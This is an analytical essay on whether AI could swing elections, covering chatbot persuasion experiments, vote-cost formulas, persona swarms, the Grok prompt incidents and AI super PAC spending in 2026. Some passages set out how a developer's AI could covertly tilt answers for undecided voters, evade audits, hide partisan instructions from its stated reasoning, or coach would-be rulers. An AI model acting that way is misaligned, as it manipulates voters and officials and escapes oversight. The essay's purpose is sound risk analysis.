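The American result may have been weaker because few Americans had anything left to learn about Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Another of the team's experiments fits this explanation. In Massachusetts, a chatbot discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs with about 500 people. Strong opponents ended up 15 points more favourable, on a 100-point scale, than opponents in a comparison group. Persuasive AI may therefore matter most in primaries, local races and referendums, where voters know less and often have no party label to guide them.

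The team contacted the American participants again more than a month later, and about 84% responded. The researchers estimate that 34% of the shift in candidate preference measured just after the conversation lasted, along with 50% of the shift in stated votes for Harris and 63% of the shift for Trump. If everyone who didn't respond had gone back to their original view, the figures would be 25%, 37% and 43%.

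These estimates are less certain than they look. When the researchers directly compared the two groups at follow-up, about a quarter of the original gap in candidate preference remained, and this remaining gap could be due to chance. They argue that a direct comparison often misses effects that have shrunk. In their simulations, it detected the effect 41% of the time, compared with 85% for their preferred method. A third is a reasonable estimate of how much of the effect lasts, but the true figure could be much lower.

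### What ordinary campaigning achieves

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reviewed 40 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted randomly selected voters and researchers compared them with voters who weren't contacted. The average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. The paper also reported nine new experiments, which greatly increased the evidence on personal contact. Their average effect was also zero.

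*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the chatbot study, gives a slightly higher estimate for political advertising, a shift of less than one percentage point in vote choice. According to the Cornell press release, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about four times as far as ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

However, an effect measured in a survey can be much smaller in a real campaign. Survey participants have agreed to pay attention, and researchers question them minutes later. At home, the same people might leave the room during the ad, or see ten ads for the other side before election day. The fair comparison is therefore between chatbots and ads that were both tested in surveys, and in this study the chatbots were more persuasive. Comparing the chatbots' survey results with the zero effect found in field experiments would not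 show that AI can succeed where human campaigners fail.

An average effect of zero can also include a few successes. Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state's presidential race, using the results to choose whom to visit gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition. This approach may be a better model for a superintelligent campaign than a very eloquent chatbot. An AI could run thousands of such experiments at once and stop talking to people it had no chance of winning over.

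### The price of a vote

A political chatbot can persuade only the people who choose to talk to it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this limit in the cost of persuasion.

Two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people compared chatbots with a video and campaign ads. In the first, a chatbot based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. It shifted people's views by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case shifted them by 0.35. Five weeks later, both effects had fallen to about 0.2 points. In the second experiment, 30- to 60-second campaign ads were at least as persuasive as a newer chatbot across three issues.

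This seems to contradict the Cornell comparison, in which chatbots did four times as well as ads. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues tested opinions on policies, which ads also change fairly easily. Their chatbots also typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. In the later contests with human experts, the AI wrote about six times as much, and its advantage seemed to come from how much it could say.

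Chen and colleagues then tried to recruit people for conversations in three ways. They assumed that each conversation would raise support by 5 percentage points in the long run, as the first experiment had found, and divided the cost of a conversation by 0.05:

| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
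| Prolific, a website for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video ads on YouTube, for comparison | No conversation | $100 |

A "vote" here is a person who comes to support a policy, and changing someone's choice of president would probably cost more.

The comparison with YouTube depends heavily on one assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest, 1%, but assumed that chatbots would keep 100% of their survey effect. They acknowledge that this could flatter the chatbots. With a 5-point survey effect and 5 cents per viewing, the cost per vote of a YouTube ad is

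$0.05 / (0.05 × share of the effect that survives) = $1 / share that survives.

If ads keep 1% of their survey effect, that cost is $100. At the experts' median of 14%, it is about $7, far cheaper than any of the chatbots. No chatbot is cheaper than ads if ads keep more than about 2%. The estimate that AI persuasion costs less, which Simon also cites, is therefore weak evidence that AI gives a campaign more votes per dollar.

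The recruitment figures are more informative because they show that the hard part is finding enough people who want to talk to the chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw the ad with the $1 reward, only 73, fewer than 1%, made at least two statements to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. At the trial's prices, this would cost about $4 million, a small sum for a presidential campaign or an AI company.

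### How far could a chatbot move the margin?

The evidence so far can be put into a rough formula. For a campaign that talks with its opponent's supporters, the change in the winning margin is

2 × B × C × S × L × (1 − R).

B is the share of voters who back the opponent, C is the share of them who talk with the chatbot, and S is the share of those who then switch sides. L is the share of the effect that lasts until election day, and R is the share that the other side cancels out. The 2 is there because each switch takes one vote from one candidate and gives one to the other.

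Suppose half of voters back the opponent, a tenth of them talk with the chatbot, 4% of those switch, a third of the effect lasts, and the other side does nothing. The margin changes by

2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.04 × 1/3 = 0.0013,

or about 0.13 percentage points. If every opposing voter had the conversation, the change would be about 1.3 points.

The 4% comes from Rand's figure of one in 25, which describes all respondents rather than opponents, so it needs checking against the measured changes in voting intention. In the American experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share intending to vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points and, judging from the other figures, lowered Trump's share by about 0.8, changing the margin by 2.9 points. The pro-Trump chatbot changed the margin by about 2.3 points in the other direction. Both changes are well below the 4 points that the formula gives before any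 of the effect fades.

However, effects on stated votes seem to fade less than effects on candidate preference. With the 50% and 63% estimates instead of one third, a campaign that talked with every voter would still be ahead by 1.4 to 1.6 points a month later. The two corrections nearly cancel out, so 1.3 points is a fair estimate for full reach, provided people vote as they say they will.

Some recent elections were close enough for this to matter. The table shows the formula's estimate of how many of the winner's supporters the losing side would have needed to talk with to win. The estimate for Poland is based on Rand's one in ten instead of one in 25, and on the assumption that the effect fades as it did in America.

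| Election | Winning margin (percentage points) | Share of opposing voters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, US presidential election, 2020 | 0.24 | 18% |
| Wisconsin, US presidential election, 2024 | 0.86 | 64% |
| Pennsylvania, US presidential election, 2024 | 1.7 | More than all of them |
| Poland, presidential runoff, 2025 | 1.8 | 53% |

Harris needed Pennsylvania to win in 2024, so on these assumptions even talking with every Trump voter in the state a month before the election would not have been enough. The effect of conversations in the last few days would have faded less. With the full 2.9-point change, her campaign could have won Pennsylvania by talking with about 58% of the state's voters.

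By comparison, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the ad in the recruitment trial held a real conversation. If every adult in Wisconsin had seen that ad, it would have produced about 40,000 conversations and 2,000 votes, in a state Trump won by about 29,000 votes.

Control of a legislature can depend on far fewer votes. In 2024, Republicans won the House of Representatives by 220 seats to 215. They won their three closest races by about 7,300 votes in total, so fewer than 4,000 of their voters in those districts could have given Democrats the majority by switching. If 4% of opposing voters switch after a conversation with an AI, and a third of those stay switched, one conversation in 75 wins a lasting vote. A campaign would then have needed about 275,000 conversations. These would have cost about $1 million, but nearly half the opposing voters in those districts would have had to agree to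 talk.

By the same formula, if a superhuman persuader reached a tenth of opposing voters a month before the election, it would have to make about half of them switch, rather than 4%, to overturn the result in Pennsylvania. In the contests with human experts, current AI already won over about half of the people who opposed a policy statement. The superhuman persuader would have to be as good at changing someone's choice of president as current AI is at changing their opinion on a single policy.

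Opponents would also try to persuade voters. If both American campaigns had used chatbots as good as those in the study and reached the same voters, the 2.9-point gain for Harris and the 2.3-point gain for Trump would mostly have cancelled out, leaving Harris with a net gain of about 0.6 points. A campaign with exclusive access to such a chatbot would still face its rival's ads, canvassers and friendly newspapers.

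The formula leaves out turnout, where the chatbots also had some success. Among supporters who had not already said they were certain to vote, talking with their own candidate's chatbot instead of the opponent's raised their stated likelihood of voting by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. Getting a supporter to vote changes the margin by one vote, half as much as converting an opponent, but supporters may be much easier to recruit for a conversation.

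### Persona swarms

AI could reach people who would never open a political chatbot by joining conversations they are already having. In January 2026, an article in the journal Science warned of swarms of AI-controlled personas. These are large numbers of fake social media accounts, each with its own identity and memory, that work together towards a shared goal and adjust to how people respond.

Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeat the same messages, which makes them fairly easy to spot. A persona in a swarm could spend months discussing football or childcare before it mentions an election. It could disagree with other members of the swarm about small things and gradually come to agree with them about a candidate. A real person in the group might then conclude that most people like them had come to support that candidate, even if no single message was especially persuasive.

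A swarm would therefore reach a larger share of voters, though each contact would probably have less effect. In the large British study that Simon describes, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single static messages. On that basis, a post would have about two thirds of a conversation's effect on someone paid to read it, and probably less on most social media users, who scroll past.

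Suppose, for illustration, that a swarm reached 60% of opposing voters and influenced each a quarter as much as a conversation would. It would move the margin as much as conversations with 15% of them, or about 0.2 points. That could have nearly closed the gap in Georgia in 2020, but would have made little difference in most elections. The calculation leaves out the effect of apparent consensus, which could be larger or smaller than the effect of the messages.

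In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, researchers showed that an AI can pass unnoticed in an online forum. Running thousands of personas for months without being caught is much harder, because the personas must stay consistent and the platform can see data that other users can't, such as when accounts were created and which devices they use. The first developer's AI might be better at hiding patterns in this data. But a basic swarm of personas needs only widely available models, so parties and foreign governments could run their own, and voters might face several swarms at once.

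### What happened in 2024 and 2026

Many people expected AI to disrupt the 2024 elections. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation during that year's British general election. They lacked evidence that such material had measurably changed the result of the American presidential election, but this was mainly because there was too little data on how it affected voters, so an effect can't be ruled out.

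In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon gives several reasons why the effect is likely to stay limited. People hold political views stubbornly and distrust political messages, and new messages compete for attention with everything else people see. He also recalls Cambridge Analytica, which claimed to have used personal data to sway voters in 2016. Later research largely debunked claims about the power of such targeting, but by then many people believed them.

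Campaigns used AI much more in the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported in late October that observers had identified more than 200 AI-made commercials. The NPR story *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (NHPR, 2026) cites a Wesleyan Media Project estimate that campaigns and their backers spent at least $187 million on such ads. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

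Strategists and analysts told NPR that the ads had not made a memorable difference. Many were absurd. One showed Democratic politicians in Greek armour, plotting inside a wooden horse to take over Michigan. A programmer in Texas remembered thinking the ads he saw were clearly fake, but could not recall what any of them said. Connecticut Public, which carried the same story, describes several deepfake ads that Ken Paxton's campaign and his supporters ran in the Texas Senate race. One ad in the Republican primary showed Paxton's opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat. Paxton won the primary but then lost to the Democrat James Talarico.

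Neither Paxton's victory nor his defeat is good evidence of whether the ads worked. The president's party usually does badly in midterm elections, and Republicans bought most of the AI ads. To measure the ads' effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see them. Even then, a change of 0.13 points would be far too small for an analyst to notice in the results.

AI-generated ads are also a poor test of what chatbots can do. AI mostly replaced the actors, cameras and editors, which made the ads cheaper and quicker to produce. A viewer still watches for 30 seconds and can't raise an objection and hear an answer. The laboratory results depend on long replies full of claims about whatever the person has just said. An ad made with AI could fail for the same reasons as any other ad, so its failure would be weak evidence about how well chatbots persuade in conversation.

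Text messages are closer to the experiments than ads are. Some campaigns tried AI texting in 2026, mainly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). A campaign that used AI to text a random half of its list could find out fairly cheaply whether the conversations changed how people voted. We would learn more about premise 3 from such a trial than from another year of spending on AI-generated ads.

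### Would slightly superhuman skill be enough?

Simon thinks persuasion is the easy part, and that getting someone's attention and shifting a settled view are much harder. Karthik Tadepalli likewise argued in November 2026 that the persuasive power AI shows in laboratories has not appeared in the world. If AI were a far better persuader than humans, some campaign, company or cult would probably have used it to spectacular effect by now.

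This is good evidence against the idea that AI can already talk an electorate into anything. It is weaker evidence about a first developer of superintelligence, because the 2024 and 2026 campaigns used AI mostly to make content, and no side had exclusive access to a system far ahead of everyone else's. Simon's strongest argument holds however eloquent chatbots become, because a chatbot cannot persuade someone who never talks to it.

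*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on an online forum, suggests a way around this. The AI finds ambitious people and helps them rise to power, instead of persuading millions of voters. The essay is about an AI with aims of its own, but the strategy would also suit an AI that obeys a developer. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over states with human abilities, so an AI only slightly better than the best humans should be able to coach someone to do it. The AI could back many people and put more effort into those who made progress, so it would not have to pick the right person at the start.

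Backing many people raises the chance that at least one reaches high office. If each of 20 people had a 5% chance and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. But their chances would not be independent, because a scandal that exposed the scheme could bring down all 20. The historical examples also make success look more likely than it is, since we remember the few would-be dictators who succeeded and forget the many who failed. The essay accepts that most fail, but argues that an AI could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did, or help to cause one.

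A human developer also faces the risk that a politician who wins the highest office with its help, and so controls the police, the courts and the tax office, may no longer want a patron. The developer would need a lasting hold over its candidates, such as their dependence on its AI for advice. Superhuman persuasion could help maintain that dependence, but this would mean influencing a few powerful people rather than an electorate.

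The essay begins with an objection from the author's friend, who called power "mostly an efficient market". In such a market, people quickly exploit any easy way to gain power, so few easy ways remain. People also notice when something strange is happening and push back. A society under attack starts to change its behaviour at once, unlike software, which stays vulnerable until somebody fixes it.

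If the public came to see AI as a tool of one party, it might lose much of its power to persuade. Some experimental evidence supports this. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a survey experiment with 2,144 Americans, run in December 2025 and January 2026, in which ChatGPT tried to talk each person out of an economic belief that most economists reject. It persuaded people less if they had first read a warning that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Lin and colleagues also found that, in Canada, a person's general trust in AI was the most important predictor of how much a chatbot persuaded them.

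General awareness of persuasion gives less protection, though. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to change their minds. Many still shifted their views. Warnings about bias also work only if people know which side the AI is on, and a developer that gave its AI a secret loyalty would try to hide it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that an AI could influence a person's allies, constituents and news as well as the person. Someone who distrusts chatbots could therefore still be influenced by a friend who uses one.

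Rival parties are probably a stronger defence than sceptical voters. A party that starts losing unexpectedly has a strong reason to find out why, and once it knows, it can copy the method, expose it or campaign against it. An advantage small enough to escape notice would decide only close elections.

This defence takes time, however. Voters learned to distrust earlier kinds of propaganda over years, and a party may have to lose an election or two before it changes course. A first developer in the middle of an intelligence explosion might need to swing only one election. Its AI could also improve faster than its opponents adapt, so that they would always be preparing for the previous version. The developer would still need to have a large lead at the time of an election, and a way to reach far more voters than any political chatbot has so far.

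## Other means of political influence open to a developer

An assistant that people already open every day to write emails or plan meals gives its developer the audience that a campaign chatbot has to recruit. Several technology companies have products with more than a billion weekly users. Suppose half of a country's voters use one of these products, and a slight political slant makes one user in 200 switch from candidate B to candidate A. The winning margin then changes by

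2 × 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.005,

or half a percentage point, about twice the margin in Georgia in 2020. Nobody has shown that a slight slant changes one vote in 200. Most experiments have used heavy slants and measured opinions a few minutes later.

### Assistants that take sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media with half of these people and against it with the other half. Judges who rated the finished posts sentence by sentence found that people with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone.

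Laziness was only part of the reason. Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% whole from its suggestions. Those who spent four to six minutes on their posts still moved about half as far as those who finished in under 160 seconds. The assistant also seems to have changed what people thought. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

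Few people noticed the slant. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. The people a developer most wants to convert are therefore more likely to notice a slant, but most of them still missed this one, even though 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side. Jakesch and colleagues had deliberately chosen a strong slant and a topic on which few people have firm views.

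The newer *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people on more divisive subjects. These included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side. They moved further than when people read similar suggestions as fixed text, and warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests an explanation. People with an opinionated assistant spent their effort judging and developing its ideas instead of searching their own memories for ideas.

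Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested conversations instead of autocomplete. They gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a neutral, liberal or conservative version of a chatbot. Participants first formed opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They then played a mayor dividing money between services such as schools and policing. Members of both parties moved toward the chatbot's slant, even when it went against their own party. But the researchers chose topics most people know little about, so the result applies better to a local referendum than to a presidential race.

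An honest assistant can make voters harder to fool. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes an experiment with about 3,000 people. Those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true claims from false ones, by about as much as those who used ordinary web searches. This is good for democracy while the assistant stays honest, but it also gives a dishonest developer an opportunity, because people who have found an assistant reliable on many questions have little reason to check the next answer.

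Commercial assistants also tend to agree with whoever is using them, which makes it harder to slant their answers the same way for everyone. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that when six models received cues that the user was conservative, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans' fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. A product that agrees with everyone may harden opinions on both sides without helping either candidate. To favour one candidate, the developer would have to override this tendency, which users seem to like.

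### Search results and social feeds

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) describes the best-known experiments on slanted search results. In these experiments, 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India used a mock search engine. Everyone in an experiment could read the same pages about two candidates, but some groups saw pages favouring one candidate first.

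Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. This figure is easy to misread. They calculated

(supporters after the search − supporters before it) / supporters before it,

so if 50 of 100 undecided voters lean towards a candidate and 60 do so afterwards, the shift is 20%, although only ten people have changed their minds. If undecided voters make up a tenth of the electorate, those ten people in a hundred are 1% of all voters.

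The American participants were also choosing between candidates for prime minister of Australia, whom most knew almost nothing about. The shift was about 11% in India, where participants were choosing in their own 2014 national election. Participants also got all their information from one source in one short session. Epstein later claimed that Google had moved at least 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. Critics pointed out that his data on actual search results came from 95 people, only 21 of them undecided. Amit Singhal, then Google's head of search, had already denied that the company ever re-ranked results to manipulate users' opinions.

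The laboratory effect has held up better than the claims about real elections. In a 2017 follow-up with 3,600 people, Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues measured a shift of 39%. A warning that the ranking was biased cut this to 22%, and a more detailed warning cut it to 14%. Warnings may work better for search rankings than for writing assistants because a searcher who distrusts the ranking can scroll down to the other side's pages.

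Experiments on social feeds have the advantage of studying people on real platforms for weeks. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The share who prioritised issues that Republicans emphasise rose by about five percentage points, but their party identification did not change.

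Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. The algorithm had led people to follow more conservative activists, and they kept following those activists afterwards. This may help explain why Guess and colleagues (2023) found no clear effect on political attitudes when they gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. They tested only the removal of an algorithm that could already have shaped whom people followed for years.

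A feed can also change how voters feel about the other party. During the 2024 campaign, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users. After ten days, the users' feelings about the other party had changed by about two points on a 100-point scale. A change of this size across most voters could matter in a close race, but none of these studies measured votes.

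### When Grok's instructions changed

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the clearest case of a developer's product pushing political claims on users. Its replies often appear publicly on X, which Musk also owns. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

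On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Users noticed within hours. The next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had added an instruction to Grok's prompt to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, review changes to them and have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

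In July, xAI officially changed Grok's prompt after Musk had complained that Grok relied too much on mainstream media. The new instructions were to assume that the media's opinions were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction about political incorrectness that day. Four days later, it apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior", which it attributed to an update that had made Grok echo users' extremist posts for 16 hours.

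In all three cases, outsiders noticed quickly because the content was absurd or the instruction was visible. Smaller changes took longer to document. The New York Times reported in September that it had asked different versions of Grok 41 political questions. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. After Musk complained about Grok's answer that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation, the next day's version named low birth rates instead. Someone who asked only once would have had no reason to suspect the answer had changed.

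The Grok episodes are better evidence that a developer can change a chatbot's political answers than that such changes win votes. They also show how few people are needed to change the answers, since by xAI's own account one employee added the February instruction without anyone's approval.

### Would anyone catch a smaller tilt?

Suppose an assistant that used to favour each of two candidates in half of its comparisons now favours one of them in 52%. An outsider who collected about 4,900 answers would have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test. Collecting them would cost very little, so a uniform tilt in a popular product would be hard to keep secret, at least if someone had recorded how the product behaved before.

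A developer could instead restrict the tilt to users who seem undecided and live in a closely contested state. Test accounts might never see it, and outsiders can't compare private conversations the way they can compare Grok's public replies. The model's explanations might not reveal the tilt either. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), GPT-3.5 followed instructions to answer as a partisan and hide it. The political identity influenced its answers but appeared in none of its stated reasoning.

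Restricting the tilt to fewer users also reduces its effect. If only a tenth of the assistant's users see it, the share of them who switch must be ten times as large to produce the same change in the margin. Detecting a tilt also doesn't prove that the developer intended it, because most political questions have no agreed neutral answer and models often change for other reasons. The developer can call a small tilt an accident, as xAI called its cruder ones unauthorised. Even an unproven accusation could weaken the tilt, since people are harder to persuade once they think a chatbot opposes their party. Republicans are already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT does, according to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*.

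### Officials and rivals

Changing a law can require far fewer people than winning an election. Suppose a bill needs one more vote in a committee, five members are undecided, and each has a 10% chance of supporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If better arguments double each member's chance, the total rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. On average, the arguments have changed only half a vote. (The calculation assumes that the members decide independently, which colleagues on a committee rarely do.)

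Some officials already ask AI for advice. In 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he regularly used AI tools for a second opinion. New Scientist obtained records showing that Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. There is no public evidence that a developer has skewed its AI's advice to a particular official. Trying this with current systems would be risky, because officials also hear from civil servants, party colleagues and lobbyists, who would point out a bad recommendation. The developer would face less risk if those advisers used the same assistant, as they do in Kastner's scenario.

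Private information could be more useful to a developer than eloquence. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and money, and Altman has said that these conversations lack the legal privilege that covers talks with a doctor or lawyer. A developer that searched an official's conversations could learn what worries them, what they want and what they would hate to see published. It is well documented that developers hold such conversations, but the idea that one would use them against an official is conjecture. An employee who found out could end the scheme by telling a journalist.

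Much damaging material about politicians is already public, but scattered. Page describes Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists built in 2016 to find suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. They published what it found so that anyone could check it. A developer could have a much better system read every speech, contract and property record of every legislator, and keep the results private. The developer could then offer a politician its silence, or give the material to a rival at the right moment. Even if every revelation were true, the selection would be unfair, because nobody would hear about the scandals of the developer's friends.

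Political opponents already try to discredit each other through ordinary attack campaigns. In 2026, for example, AI investors and executives paid for one against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written his state's AI safety law. AI could make such campaigns cheaper and better aimed. It is much less certain that AI could ruin a politician who had done nothing wrong, since politicians can respond to attacks and have allies in the press.

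Dependence on a single supplier is the best-documented of these kinds of influence, although the main example comes from rockets and satellites. Mukunda's opinion column *Trillionaires and republics will be a toxic mix* notes that the US Space Force keeps giving SpaceX launches that SpaceX's only competitor cannot carry out. In 2022, Musk declined to extend the company's satellite internet service over Crimea, which stalled a planned Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. When he and Trump fell out in 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts and Musk threatened to ground the capsule that NASA needs to reach the space station, but both backed down within hours.

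Mukunda sees the standoff as two rival courts negotiating a ceasefire, but it also shows that Musk was far from capturing the government. He could seriously harm it but could not tell it what to do, and his companies needed its money.

AI companies had less of this power in early 2026 because the government could turn to their competitors. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon got six months to phase them out, which suggests that replacing an AI supplier was awkward but possible. If one developer were far ahead of all others, the government might have no replacement for its system. A threat to withdraw that system from the army, the tax office and the hospitals could then sway a president whom the system's arguments had never persuaded. The threat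 could equally lead the president to seize the company, so it would work best if it stayed implicit.

### What AI money bought in 2026

The American midterms tested how much political influence the AI industry could gain through money alone. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks, each with a Republican and a Democratic arm, led the fight over AI regulation.

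Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First wants stricter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*), and Anthropic gave $40 million to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. This condition restrains the network only partly, because a gift that pays for its other work leaves more of its remaining funds for campaigns.

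A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, opposes candidates whom the AI industry supports. Musk spent far more than all three, but he spent it to support Republicans generally rather than to influence AI policy.

| Spender | Amount | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates won |
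| Guardrails Alliance | More than $1.3 million | Both candidates it opposed lost, and one it supported won |
| Elon Musk | $486 million or more | 2 of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won |

The figures for the two large networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, those for Guardrails Alliance from UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and Musk's from Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). Porter (2026), in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed*, cites a CNBC tally that puts Musk's total at $515 million and a BBC count in which 44 of the 106 candidates Musk supported lost. The BBC count shows a much better record than two wins in 40, presumably because it includes safe candidates who got small sums.

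Totals for the networks vary too. Stan cites a tracker that found $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate seats, well below the two networks' combined $117 million. Some of the gap may be spending on state races and other activities. Adding up committee accounts can also count the same dollar twice. By mid-October, Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52 million, but $47 million of that went to other committees (Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026)). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), an advocacy group's case study, counts over $180 million in donations from AI developers and their leaders and investors to industry-affiliated groups.

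Leading the Future's success rate of 85% says little about its influence, because it mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. In late October, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The races in which the outcome was in doubt are more informative:

| Race | Main spending | Result |
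|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First $15 million for Alex Bores, Leading the Future $8 million against | Bores lost |
| North Carolina House seat, Democratic primary | Public First $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana House seat | Leading the Future's Republican arm $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
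| Texas, Senate | Musk at least $215 million for Ken Paxton | Paxton lost, with just under 43% |

The Bores race is Leading the Future's best-known success, but the side backing Bores spent almost twice as much, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's money may have removed one determined opponent, or Lasher may have won for reasons unrelated to AI. The network also lost donor support after the race. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

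Primaries seem to be where outside money works best. On election night, a tracker of AI and cryptocurrency money showed that donors had got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (White, in *Election results*). However, only 72% of the money was spent on the winning side, so the failures were mostly expensive. Many of the 80 must have been easy wins for incumbents.

By November, AI money had a further problem because voters disliked where it came from. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) quotes one ad that praises a Utah Democrat for having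 "fought back against MAGA" and another, from the Republican side of the AI money, that calls a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The networks were using messages that already worked locally rather than persuading anyone about AI.

### Money compared with persuasion

Musk's spending in Texas gives a rough check on the price of a vote. Chen and colleagues estimated that YouTube ads win a supporter for a policy for about $100. At that price, Musk's $215 million would have bought 2.15 million votes. If nine million Texans voted, somewhat more than in the 2022 midterm, Paxton received about 3.9 million votes. Without Musk's money he would have had only about 1.7 million, or 19%, which is implausibly low for a Republican in Texas. So each vote must have cost far more than $100, if the money won any at all. Paxton's opponent also used the spending as a line of attack.

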